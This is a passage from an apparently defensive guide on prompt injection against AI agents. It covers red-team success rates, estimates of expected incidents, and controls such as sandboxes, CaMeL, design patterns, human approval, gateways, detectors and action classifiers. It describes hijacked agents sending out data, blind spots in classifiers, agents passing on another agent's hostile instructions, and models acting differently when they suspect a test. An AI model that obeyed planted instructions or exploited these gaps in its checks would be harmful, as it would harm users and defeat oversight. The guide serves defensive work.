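| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 |
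| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked robust in this setting in July because the attacker was weaker. (Its rate against the earlier Shade rose from 0.56% to 2.68% between the two cards, probably because in September 57% of its requests went to the less robust Opus 4.8.)

Fable 5.1's figures are harder to interpret because a filter sent about 64% of its requests in the stronger test to Opus 4.8, which accounted for every successful attack. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the filter may have passed the more dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. Users get the combined system, so its figure of 56.87% is the relevant one for this test.

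Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a realistic threat because it had practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually can't practise on a company's internal assistant, but they can subscribe to a mass-market coding agent and repeatedly try attacks on their own copy. For such products, the high figures deserve more weight than Anthropic gives them.

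### Why fifteen attempts are not fifteen independent chances

It is tempting to calculate the risk from repeated attacks with the formula for independent events. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For GPT-5.6 Sol, $p$ is 3.1%, so the formula gives a 38% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The measured rate was 20.0%. The formula also overestimates the rate for other models.

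| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, July benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, July benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

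The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The per-attempt rate is an average over all of them, and the successes pile up in the easy ones. Once an attacker has broken a scenario, further successes there add nothing to the chance of breaking it at least once. If $p_s$ is the success rate in scenario $s$ and there are $S$ scenarios, the average chance of success within $k$ attempts is

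$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left[1-(1-p_s)^k\right].$$

This equals the simple formula only if every $p_s$ is the same, and is otherwise lower for any $k$ above 1.

An invented example comes close to Sol's figures. Suppose attacks work 14% of the time in 22% of scenarios and never work in the rest. The average per-attempt success rate is $0.22\times0.14$, or 3.1%. In the vulnerable scenarios, at least one of 15 attempts succeeds about 90% of the time, so the average over all scenarios is $0.22\times0.90$, or 20%. Real success rates surely vary less neatly across scenarios, but variation of this size is enough to explain the gap.

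In the computer-use test of Opus 5, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the simple formula predicts that 200 attempts on each of the 14 scenarios would succeed at least once in about nine of them. In the test, about 15 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario.

Attempts can also resemble one another. Dziemian and colleagues found one family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. An agent that resists one attack in such a family will probably resist the next, so testing ten variations of one attack provides less information than testing ten independent attacks.

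The lower measured figure gives an operator little reassurance, because it averages over scenarios and may not fit any particular deployment. In the invented example, a company's agent has either a 90% chance of being compromised within 15 attempts or no chance at all, so the 20% average is wrong in both cases. The company can find out which case applies only by testing its own agent. An adaptive attacker may also do better than the simple formula predicts, because he can learn from each failure and raise his chance on the next attempt.

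### Expected incidents for the support assistant

Consider the shop's support assistant in its final form, which issues refunds and sends emails by itself. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

$$E=N\times q\times p,$$

where $N$ is the number of runs in the year, $q$ is the share of runs that meet an attack, and $p$ is the chance that an attack succeeds.

Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant handles 10,000 runs a day and one in 1,000 includes an attack. That makes ten attacks a day, or 3,650 a year. About 7 a year would succeed at Opus 5's July rate of 0.2%, and about 113 at Sol's 3.1%.

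The answer depends just as much on $q$, which the shop is unlikely to know, so the next table varies it. The lowest value, one in 124,000, is the share of public web pages on which Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions. The last column assumes that attackers succeed as often as the stronger Shade did against Opus 5.

| Runs that meet an attack | Attacks a year | Successes at 0.2% | Successes at 3.1% | Successes at 91% |
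|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 124,000 | 29 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 27 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 365 | 0.7 | 11 | 332 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,650 | 7 | 113 | 3,319 |

The first row would suit an assistant that opened one ordinary web page per run, where most of the injections it encountered would be pranks or attempts to keep AI systems away. A refund assistant deals with people who can gain money by fooling it, so its $q$ could be far higher.

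A second reason for caution about borrowing these rates is that the benchmark measures only indirect attacks, such as a hostile note on an order record. The success rate could be quite different when a customer types an attack into the chat.

Attackers can also repeat a claim that works, so successful attacks would probably be less evenly spread than the expected number implies. The shop might have none for two years and then 200 in a weekend, which is about the same yearly average as two a week but much harder to deal with.

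To decide whether 7 or 113 successful attacks a year is tolerable, the shop has to multiply that number by the loss from each one. If an attack wins one £40 refund, 113 of them cost £4,520 a year, which may be less than the wages of the clerk who used to approve refunds. If one attack lets a stranger send fraudulent emails to every customer, even 7 a year would be ruinous. Replacing Sol with Opus 5 cuts the expected number of successes by a factor of about 15. Preventing the assistant from emailing anyone except the customer in the conversation would reduce the worst-case loss more, with either model.

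### What laboratory rates leave out

Attackers in these tests know more than most real ones. Competitors could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. The bound doesn't cover attacks over several turns, because competitors couldn't plant something, watch how the agent reacted and follow up. The competition also used a fixed set of scenarios, whereas a real attacker can look for the weakest agent in a company.

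Failed attempts in a laboratory have no consequences for the attacker, but Anthropic points out that in real use each one raises the chance that somebody notices. This is a good argument if the operator monitors attempts and blocks the sender after the third, but it doesn't apply if the operator keeps no records. Such an operator can't count on the agent's replies to reveal an attack either, because the attacks that succeeded in the competition usually left no trace in them.

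The rates also count all successes equally, so two models with the same rate could differ greatly in the harm they would allow. One competition scenario involved marking an email about a contract deadline as read, and others involved putting a backdoor into a company's code. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks in its September test and found that all were in low-severity scenarios, which the percentage alone would not have shown.

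The testers were not fully independent of the developers. Anthropic ran the browser test on its own models and chose which results to publish. Gray Swan ran the others, but it works with the developers whose models it tests, and after the competition it gave them the attacks that had worked on their own models. Later models may have been trained on attacks similar to those in the benchmark, in which case a low score would partly reflect familiarity with them. Bias could also work against Anthropic, because Shade learned its attacks on Claude models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns against using Shade's results to compare developers for that reason. Anthropic also published the 90.93% figure and the correction to its earlier tests, even though neither helps it sell Opus 5. The figures are probably honest, but a buyer would have more reason to trust a comparison that no developer had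 commissioned.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs, in 43% of its alignment audits of Mythos 5.2, that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. These audits did not test prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the suspicion changes behaviour. If a model is more careful with planted text when it suspects a test, the injection success rates measured in the laboratory will be too low.

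An operator can avoid several of these problems by attacking a copy of its own deployment that has the same tools and settings but invented customer records. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the success rate per attempt for attackers of that skill is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row, and at a rate of 0.1% the shop with ten attacks a day could still expect three or four successes a year.

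## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Some attacks will probably succeed however well the model resists them, so an operator also needs to limit what each one can do. David C puts deterministic controls first for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum points out that nothing written in the prompt can override a limit outside the model.

Most of the controls below are designed on the assumption that some hostile text will get through and the model will sometimes obey it. They remove the tool that could do the harm, the access the tool needs, or the route by which stolen data would leave.

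### Fewer tools and narrower access

Removing a tool is the simplest control and the hardest to get around. An email assistant that can't send anything can't forward mail to a stranger, though the user then has to send every reply. Sometimes a narrower tool is enough. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that a standard command for finding files can also run programs on the files it finds, so they suggest giving an agent a tool that only searches. Someone has to write that tool, and the agent loses the flexibility of the general command.

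Least privilege limits what the remaining tools can reach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend never giving an agent more access than its user has, and giving it less wherever possible. In the booking business that Van hamme and colleagues studied, a read-only database account cut the risk rating for a faulty command cancelling valid bookings from 6 to 3 out of 9. But the agent could no longer cancel unpaid bookings either, so the developer would have to do that himself. A read-only account also doesn't prevent data theft, which requires only read access.

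Short-lived credentials limit when the agent has access. The Frontier Model Forum describes granting a permission only when a task needs it and revoking it immediately afterwards. An injection that arrives later then can't use that permission, and a stolen credential soon stops working. This doesn't help if the hostile text arrives during the task that needs the permission. It also makes recurring jobs awkward. In the Forum's example, an agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every day would need fresh permission each day.

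Some developers offer a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials. A hostile page can't get the agent to use the user's bank or email account because the agent isn't signed in to either. The agent can compare prices but can't check an order or pay with a saved card. It can still leak anything private that the user typed into the request.

### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

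A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files a program can open and which servers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must limit both. If it restricts only files, a hijacked agent can send out any secret it can read. If it restricts only the network, the agent may be able to alter files outside the sandbox, escape and regain network access.

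The operator also has to check which tools run inside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but according to Anthropic, the agent's file tools and any MCP servers still run outside it. Other setups put the whole agent in a container, but a tool can still run outside it, as the messaging tool did in the booking business. Even inside a sandbox, a coding agent that can write to a project folder can put harmful code there for a developer to run later.

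Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability. People who find this tedious may turn the sandbox off, so an operator should check that it is still running.

Restricting outgoing connections to a list of approved servers prevents a hijacked agent from sending stolen data directly to any other server. A coding agent may need only a few servers, but a research agent with such a list can't open a site that nobody thought to approve. The list also fails if an approved server can pass data on to an attacker. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its own designs because of failures involving permitted outgoing connections. A reviewer should therefore check who can read what the agent sends to each approved server, as well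 as whether the server is reputable.

A list of approved recipients is the equivalent control for messages. If the shop's mail software lets the assistant write only to the customer in the current conversation, a hijacked assistant can't send one customer's details to another or mail the entire customer list. However, a person must approve the first message to anyone new. The list also doesn't prevent harmful messages to people on it, such as the resignation letter or, in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an email that asks a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action.

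Spending caps limit the loss from an attack, though they don't stop it. Suppose an attacker finds a claim that wins a £40 refund and uses it 200 times in a weekend. The shop loses £8,000, even if it caps each refund at £40. A cap of £400 a day on all refunds would reduce the loss to £800. But once the assistant reaches the daily cap, customers with genuine claims have to wait for a clerk, and an attacker could use up the allowance just to cause trouble.

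### Dropping privileges to match the author of the text

All these limits can stay the same throughout a session. The privilege-drop rule that David C passes on instead lowers the agent's powers to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. If the prompt contains text from several people, and person $i$ has the permissions $P_i$, a strict reading leaves the agent with only the permissions they all share:

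$$P_{\text{agent}}=\bigcap_i P_i.$$

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to answer an email from a supplier. The employee can search company files and write to anyone, but the supplier can only send her mail. Once the assistant opens the supplier's message, it is no longer allowed to search the files or send anything. It can still give the employee a draft to check and send. The assistant loses these permissions whether or not the message is hostile, so nobody has to detect an attack.

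Limiting an agent to the privileges of whoever wrote its input barely reduces its usefulness when that person is also the one it is helping. A customer who asks a shop about a parcel needs access only to his own order, so an assistant with his privileges can answer him fully. The limit is much more restrictive when a stranger writes the text and someone else benefits from the agent's work, as with most email assistants. An agent that must act on strangers' mail needs a design that prevents those strangers from using the user's privileges.

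### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls the tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this idea. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address.

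1. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and calls the tools. The program is in a restricted form of the Python language, which limits what it can do.
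3. When a step requires someone to understand the notes, the interpreter gives them to the quarantined model. This model returns a value, such as an email address, and the interpreter stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the values going into it and their labels. It allows the call or refuses it. If Bob's address isn't one the user already trusts, the software can ask the user to approve the message.

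The first three steps stop hostile text from adding an action to the plan, but not from changing a value that the plan uses. An attacker who could edit the meeting notes might replace Bob's address with the attacker's own, and the unchanged plan would then send the document there. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives another case, in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the plan was going to send anyway. Labels and policies are meant to catch both.

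*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how such labels work. A value is untrusted if any of its inputs was untrusted, and the agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted text. For privacy, each value $x$ has a set of permitted readers, $r(x)$. If the agent combines $x$ and $y$ into $z$, only people who may read both may read $z$, so $r(z)=r(x)\cap r(y)$. The agent may send $z$ to a set of recipients $R$ only if $R\subseteq r(z)$. For example, a summary that draws on both a public web page and a confidential memo can go only to people with access to the memo.

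### How many tasks CaMeL can still complete

The protection has two costs. A fixed plan can't respond to surprises, and a policy may refuse something the user really wants.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the first drawback by running CaMeL without any policies on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. A coordinating agent divided each task among specialist agents. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the task turned out to need a step that the plan didn't include and that an ordinary agent would have added partway through.

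In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the second drawback by turning CaMeL's policies on and off. They ran 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, three times each. With the policies off, CaMeL still had its fixed plan and two models. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on all 97 of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and compared it with a system that can choose its next step after seeing each result.

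| Test | Less restrictive system | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, average of five models | No CaMeL | 21.6 points lower, without policies |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 66.7%, policies off | 37.5%, policies on |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8%, policies off | 37.5%, policies on |
| *SecureClaw* | 59 of 97, its own system | 29 of 97 |

The tests used different tasks and models, so the two losses can't be added together. Garby and colleagues' figures are also imprecise because they come from only 16 tasks. But all three tests found a large loss, so people would probably notice if an operator added CaMeL to an existing agent.

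Attacks almost never succeeded against CaMeL. In *SecureClaw*'s test, none of 629 did. On a separate benchmark, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might have worked on GPT-5.5, and Gray Swan's results with a stronger attacker are a good reason to expect so. CaMeL's main advantage is that even a more persuasive attack can't add a step to the plan.

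The policies added little measured protection in Garby and colleagues' test. Across both models, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs with the policies off and in none of 588 with them on. For 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan would never contain, so the fixed plan should have been enough to stop these attacks. But AgentDojo's attacks are older than CaMeL. An attacker who knew about the fixed plan would concentrate on changing values within it, which the policies are meant to prevent.

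Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these are unfair to protected agents. The comparisons count a task as failed when a policy refuses a call, although in practice the software could ask the user. They also let the unprotected agent act freely, although a careful operator would make it ask before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals per task. The usual comparison sets $k=0$ for the protected agent and leaves $k$ unlimited for the unprotected one. On AgentDojo, adding labels to a basic agent reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. That makes CaMeL and similar systems more attractive to operators who already rely heavily on approval, but does little for those who want no interruptions.

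### What CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which makes sense for a personal assistant but not for the shop's public one, where a customer can type an attack directly to the privileged model. The shop still needs ordinary software to restrict each customer to their own order. CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it would offer little protection against the malicious description in the WhatsApp case unless somebody vetted the tool first.

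Hostile text can still change the content of a permitted action. If the plan is to summarise a web page and show the summary to the user, an attacker who writes the page can make the summary false. The attacker may also be able to influence which of the plan's existing branches the interpreter follows, but can't add new ones.

Some requests let whoever controls a document decide what the agent does. Garby and colleagues built their own agent with similar protections, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No label can show whether the payment in the file is the one the user intended. The operator could forbid such payments or have someone check the payee.

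The labels can also miss leaks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's software doesn't always track how a secret influences which branch the code takes, and that repeated attempts at a failed plan can reveal information. These are fixable flaws in one implementation, but an operator shouldn't assume that every system described as deterministic enforces its rules perfectly.

CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants its agent to close or escalate every incident ticket before finishing, a rule that no check on a single call can express. The paper's method translates the whole plan into a mathematical model and checks every path through it before any tool runs. This also catches a plan that lacks a required approval, which CaMeL might detect only at the last step, after the agent has done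 most of the work.

Protection doesn't automatically carry over from one agent to another. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, three agents each ran CaMeL, and the user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Text planted in the applicant database reached the last agent as part of another agent's instructions, and the last agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass untrusted values separately from instructions. After the fix, no attack succeeded in 949 attempts on each of five models, and task completion fell by another 3.2 points on average.

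An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model design to such agents but doesn't include data policies. Instead, it restricts how the agent can use the quarantined model and adds redundant checks, but these don't guarantee protection against manipulated data.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he finds configuring such policies difficult. He still considers CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't rely on more AI. The evidence supports using CaMeL for tasks with predictable steps and data a company can label, such as paying registered suppliers, but it is a poor fit for open-ended research.

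### Six simpler design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for building an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger a consequential action. They doubt that anyone can currently make a general-purpose agent reliably safe, so each pattern rules out some kinds of task. CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern.

| Pattern | How it works | Tasks it rules out | What can still go wrong |
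|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests nobody anticipated, or any that require reading a result | A user can pick any action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds | Hostile text can change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
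| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that compare or combine the documents' own wording | A document can get its own answer wrong |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text | Tasks in which the planner must understand that text | The second model can return false or harmful text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any tool runs | Tasks whose steps nobody can foresee | Hostile text can change values within the program |
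| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's wording once the model has turned it into a query | Answers that depend on the original wording or tone | The user can still influence the query |

Context minimisation is the pattern most directly aimed at a hostile user. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer tries to get a car dealer's chatbot to offer a large discount. The model turns his message into a search for current offers, and the software then deletes the message. The model writes its reply from the search results alone, so his argument for a discount is not in its context when it quotes the price. Deleting the message also means that the reply to a complicated question might leave parts of it unanswered.

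The restrictions have to be tight. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that commits in advance to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. If hijacked, the assistant could still use these commands to put confidential files on a public drive. With map-reduce, the assistant could instead get a yes-or-no answer about each file, so a malicious file could affect only how the assistant treated that file.

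Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. Peters-Gill and colleagues' results suggest this may be optimistic for longer tasks. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' own examples, a user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan can include a search and a reply, but the sender's email has to determine what the assistant searches for.

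In one of the safest but most restrictive designs for coding agents, a quarantined model reads outside documentation and gives the main agent only a formal list of functions, perhaps with names of at most 30 characters. This leaves very little room for an attack, but it also removes the explanations and examples that programmers usually read documentation for. Many companies will find a sandbox and a restricted network more practical.

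### How often people approve the wrong thing

Human approval is meant to stop a harmful action after every earlier defence has failed. It works only if the reviewer notices the harm, so an operator should estimate its failure rate, as with any other probabilistic control.

Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cited Anthropic's finding that users approved 93% of these requests and argued that the "human in the loop" was no longer a meaningful safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later put the figure at 97%. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

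Anthropic's tests with dangerous commands are much stronger evidence. According to the software blog Hyrax, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands (the next section covers classifiers). In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for most individual and team plans.

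Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since customers get more from an agent that rarely interrupts them. The testers may also have been less careful than developers whose own files were at risk. But that can't explain the whole result, because even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

The shop can include its clerk in the earlier estimate of $N\times q\times p$ successful attacks a year. If he catches a share $d$ of the harmful actions, the expected number that get through is

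$$N\times q\times p\times(1-d).$$

A clerk who caught 13.6% of the 113 successful attacks a year estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol would let 98 through, and one who caught 90% would let 11 through. A refund is easier to judge than a shell command, so the clerk should do better than Anthropic's testers. The shop can measure his catch rate by occasionally inserting fraudulent test claims and counting how many he approves.

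How well a person checks an agent's actions depends as much on what they see as on how tired they are. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that many commands mean nothing to people who aren't programmers, and that an email is much harder to check through a voice assistant than on a screen. Even a careful user may miss private data that a hijacked agent has hidden in an ordinary-looking reply. A hijacked coding agent can also avoid asking to install a harmful package by writing code that needs it, leaving the developer to install it when the program fails.

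People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, and Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about how to build the software rather than about safety. Still, someone who rejects a plan has at least read some of it, so asking users to approve a well-described plan is probably better than asking them to approve each of its 50 steps.

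Operators can also reduce how often the agent asks the user for approval. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut approval requests by 84% in its own use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't affect anything outside the sandbox. Kolluri and colleagues let the user approve a piece of untrusted text once, instead of approving everything the agent does after reading it. If a coworker emails a list of ten jobs, the user can read and accept the list, and the agent then does all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but if the user overlooks a bad item, the agent won't ask again before acting on it.

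The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that approvals people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Anthropic's test largely supports this warning for routine requests. An agent that asks its user to approve dozens of commands an hour is nominally Tier 3, but its operator should plan as if it were Tier 4.

Requiring approval makes more sense when the action is rare and irreversible. Someone who gets one request a month to delete a production database is less likely to approve it out of habit, and a short delay does little harm compared with losing the data. But Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so rarity alone won't make people good reviewers. The request should come from ordinary software and show exactly what will change, and the company should keep a backup that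 the agent can't reach.

### Minimum controls for each tier

Except for spending caps, the controls in the table come from the published advice named beside them. Which tier each control belongs in is a judgement, and no standard requires this combination. A, B and C in the table are the three properties in the Rule of Two.

| Tier | Minimum controls | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove every tool and data source that the job doesn't need | Frontier Model Forum |
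| 2 | Also cap the agent's access at its user's, and use software to keep the third property out. With A and B, block outgoing connections, including images that load automatically. With A and C, use logged-out browsing and a sandbox without private files. With B and C, admit text only from trusted sources | Meta's Rule of Two, Frontier Model Forum, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| 3 | Cap and revoke access after each task, sandbox both files and the network, and restrict recipients. A person approves each consequential action after seeing its real details, or ordinary software reliably checks it | Meta's Rule of Two, Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic |
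| 4 | Apply Tier 3's limits on access, connections and recipients, and set them on the assumption that nobody will catch a bad action. Add per-action and daily spending caps. Fix the plan in advance where the task allows it, and require approval for anything irreversible. If the worst remaining loss is intolerable, don't use an LLM for the job | David C, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Frontier Model Forum |

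## Training, filters and gateways that try to catch attacks

Training, filters and gateways are meant to make the model obey attackers less often, or to catch a harmful action before it runs. Nearly all of them are probabilistic, unlike a permission limit, which holds even when the model obeys an attacker. An operator therefore needs to know how many attacks they miss and how much legitimate work they block.

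Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to summarise her unread mail, and one message contains a stranger's instructions to forward her private files. An operator using every common defence would have five layers between the stranger and the files.

| Layer | What it does | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks each call against access rules and logs it | Calls that take another route, and the meaning of calls that the rules permit |
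| Data marking | Labels the stranger's email as data | The model can ignore the label |
| Trained model | Puts the employee's instructions ahead of the email's | Text that passes for the user's or the operator's |
| Detector on incoming text | Scans the email before the model acts on it | Instructions that look like ordinary business |
| Classifier on outgoing calls | Judges each tool call before it runs | Where the details in the call came from |

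### The gateway

When the assistant searches the mailbox, its request goes first to the gateway, a server that calls to the model or its tools must pass through. The gateway checks whether this assistant may use the search tool on this employee's behalf, forwards the request and records it. It does the same when the assistant tries to send something. The operator can therefore set the rules once instead of relying on every team to build them into its own agent, and an investigator can find all the calls in one log.

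A fixed rule on a gateway, such as a list of approved recipients, is a deterministic control only for traffic that goes through the gateway. A developer may install an MCP server that connects directly to the mailbox, or a coding agent may contact a website with a shell command. The operator has to close these routes separately, for example by giving the mailbox password only to the gateway and blocking other outgoing connections.

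People often bypass controls that slow them down. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had either used this mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. These figures concern one coding tool's settings, and nobody seems to have published similar ones for gateways, but they suggest that many employees will avoid a gateway if they can.

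A gateway's rules also can't check whether a permitted call makes sense. Catching the resignation letter in OpenAI's test would take a person, or a model that compares the letter with the user's request. An operator can run such a model on the gateway, but that won't make it less prone to mistakes.

### Marking outside text and ranking its sources

Once the search tool returns the stranger's email, the software can mark it as outside text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three ways to do this: putting delimiters around the text, inserting a marker throughout it, or encoding it. The system prompt includes an instruction to treat marked text only as data. Marking adds little overhead and needs no retraining, and it greatly reduced the attack success rate in the paper's tests.

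Marking may not work for the intended reason, however. Google's Gemini team tested a version that inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the marker helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of the hostile text, which made the model less likely to read it as an instruction. The team therefore expected the defence to work poorly in some languages. If that is right, marking makes certain attacks harder for the model to read but doesn't help it reliably identify who wrote each piece of text.

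Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, so that the employee's request outranks anything in her mail. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. A developer can train the model to respond to a contaminated email exactly as it would to a clean one, or to prefer a response that serves the user over one that serves the attacker. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks and receives a reward for completing them without obeying planted text. Anthropic places injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply.

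A model can deal with a jailbreak by refusing the request, but an email assistant that finds an injected instruction must still summarise the rest of the mail. He and colleagues warn that a model trained on a single score for each task may learn to give up whenever anything looks suspicious. An operator comparing trained models should therefore check how many tasks each one completes under attack, as well as how many attacks it resists.

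Training is also vulnerable to the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found, in which a model treats text as the user's because it sounds like the user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked models with this kind of training in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and most of their attempts worked by passing hostile text off as the system's own.

### Checking what comes in and what goes out

The detector scans the stranger's email before the model acts on it. Anthropic calls its detector a probe, though Ye and colleagues used that word for a tool that reads a model's internal activity. According to Anthropic, the probe in Claude Code scans files, web pages and other tool results. If something looks like an injection, the software adds a warning to the agent to be suspicious and keep to the user's request.

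The agent still receives the flagged text and can use the rest of the document, so a false alarm does little harm. However, the model the attacker is trying to fool still makes the final decision. Other detectors block flagged text altogether, which is safer when the text is an attack but may leave the employee without a summary of a genuine message.

Detectors have the most trouble with text that would be harmless in another context. A supplier's request to change its bank details can be worded identically whether it is genuine or fraudulent. A detector strict enough to flag every such request would also flag a lot of normal correspondence.

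If the model follows an injected instruction anyway, a classifier that checks outgoing tool calls can still block the action. Claude Code has such a classifier in its auto mode, where software reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, which checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that hostile text in them can't reach the classifier, and removes the agent's explanations so that a hijacked agent can't use them to justify its action. In the email example, the classifier wouldn't need the stranger's message, because its input would show that the employee asked for a summary and that the assistant was about to send her files to an unknown address.

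Anthropic accepts that this design leaves the classifier unable to determine where the agent got a detail the user never mentioned. If the employee had asked the assistant to pay an invoice, the classifier would receive the account number but not its source, which could be the finance department's records or the stranger's email.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since made data exfiltration a category that the classifier should never approve, even if the user seems to want it.

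When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user, or stops the agent if no user is present. This limits how many times a hijacked agent can retry.

Teams of agents need further checks because an agent treats instructions from another agent as if a user had written them. A hijacked agent could therefore make a harmful job look authorised. Auto mode checks each job when one agent hands it to another, and reviews the second agent's actions before returning the results. If the review finds a problem, auto mode attaches a warning but still returns the results.

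### Anthropic's results with the filters on

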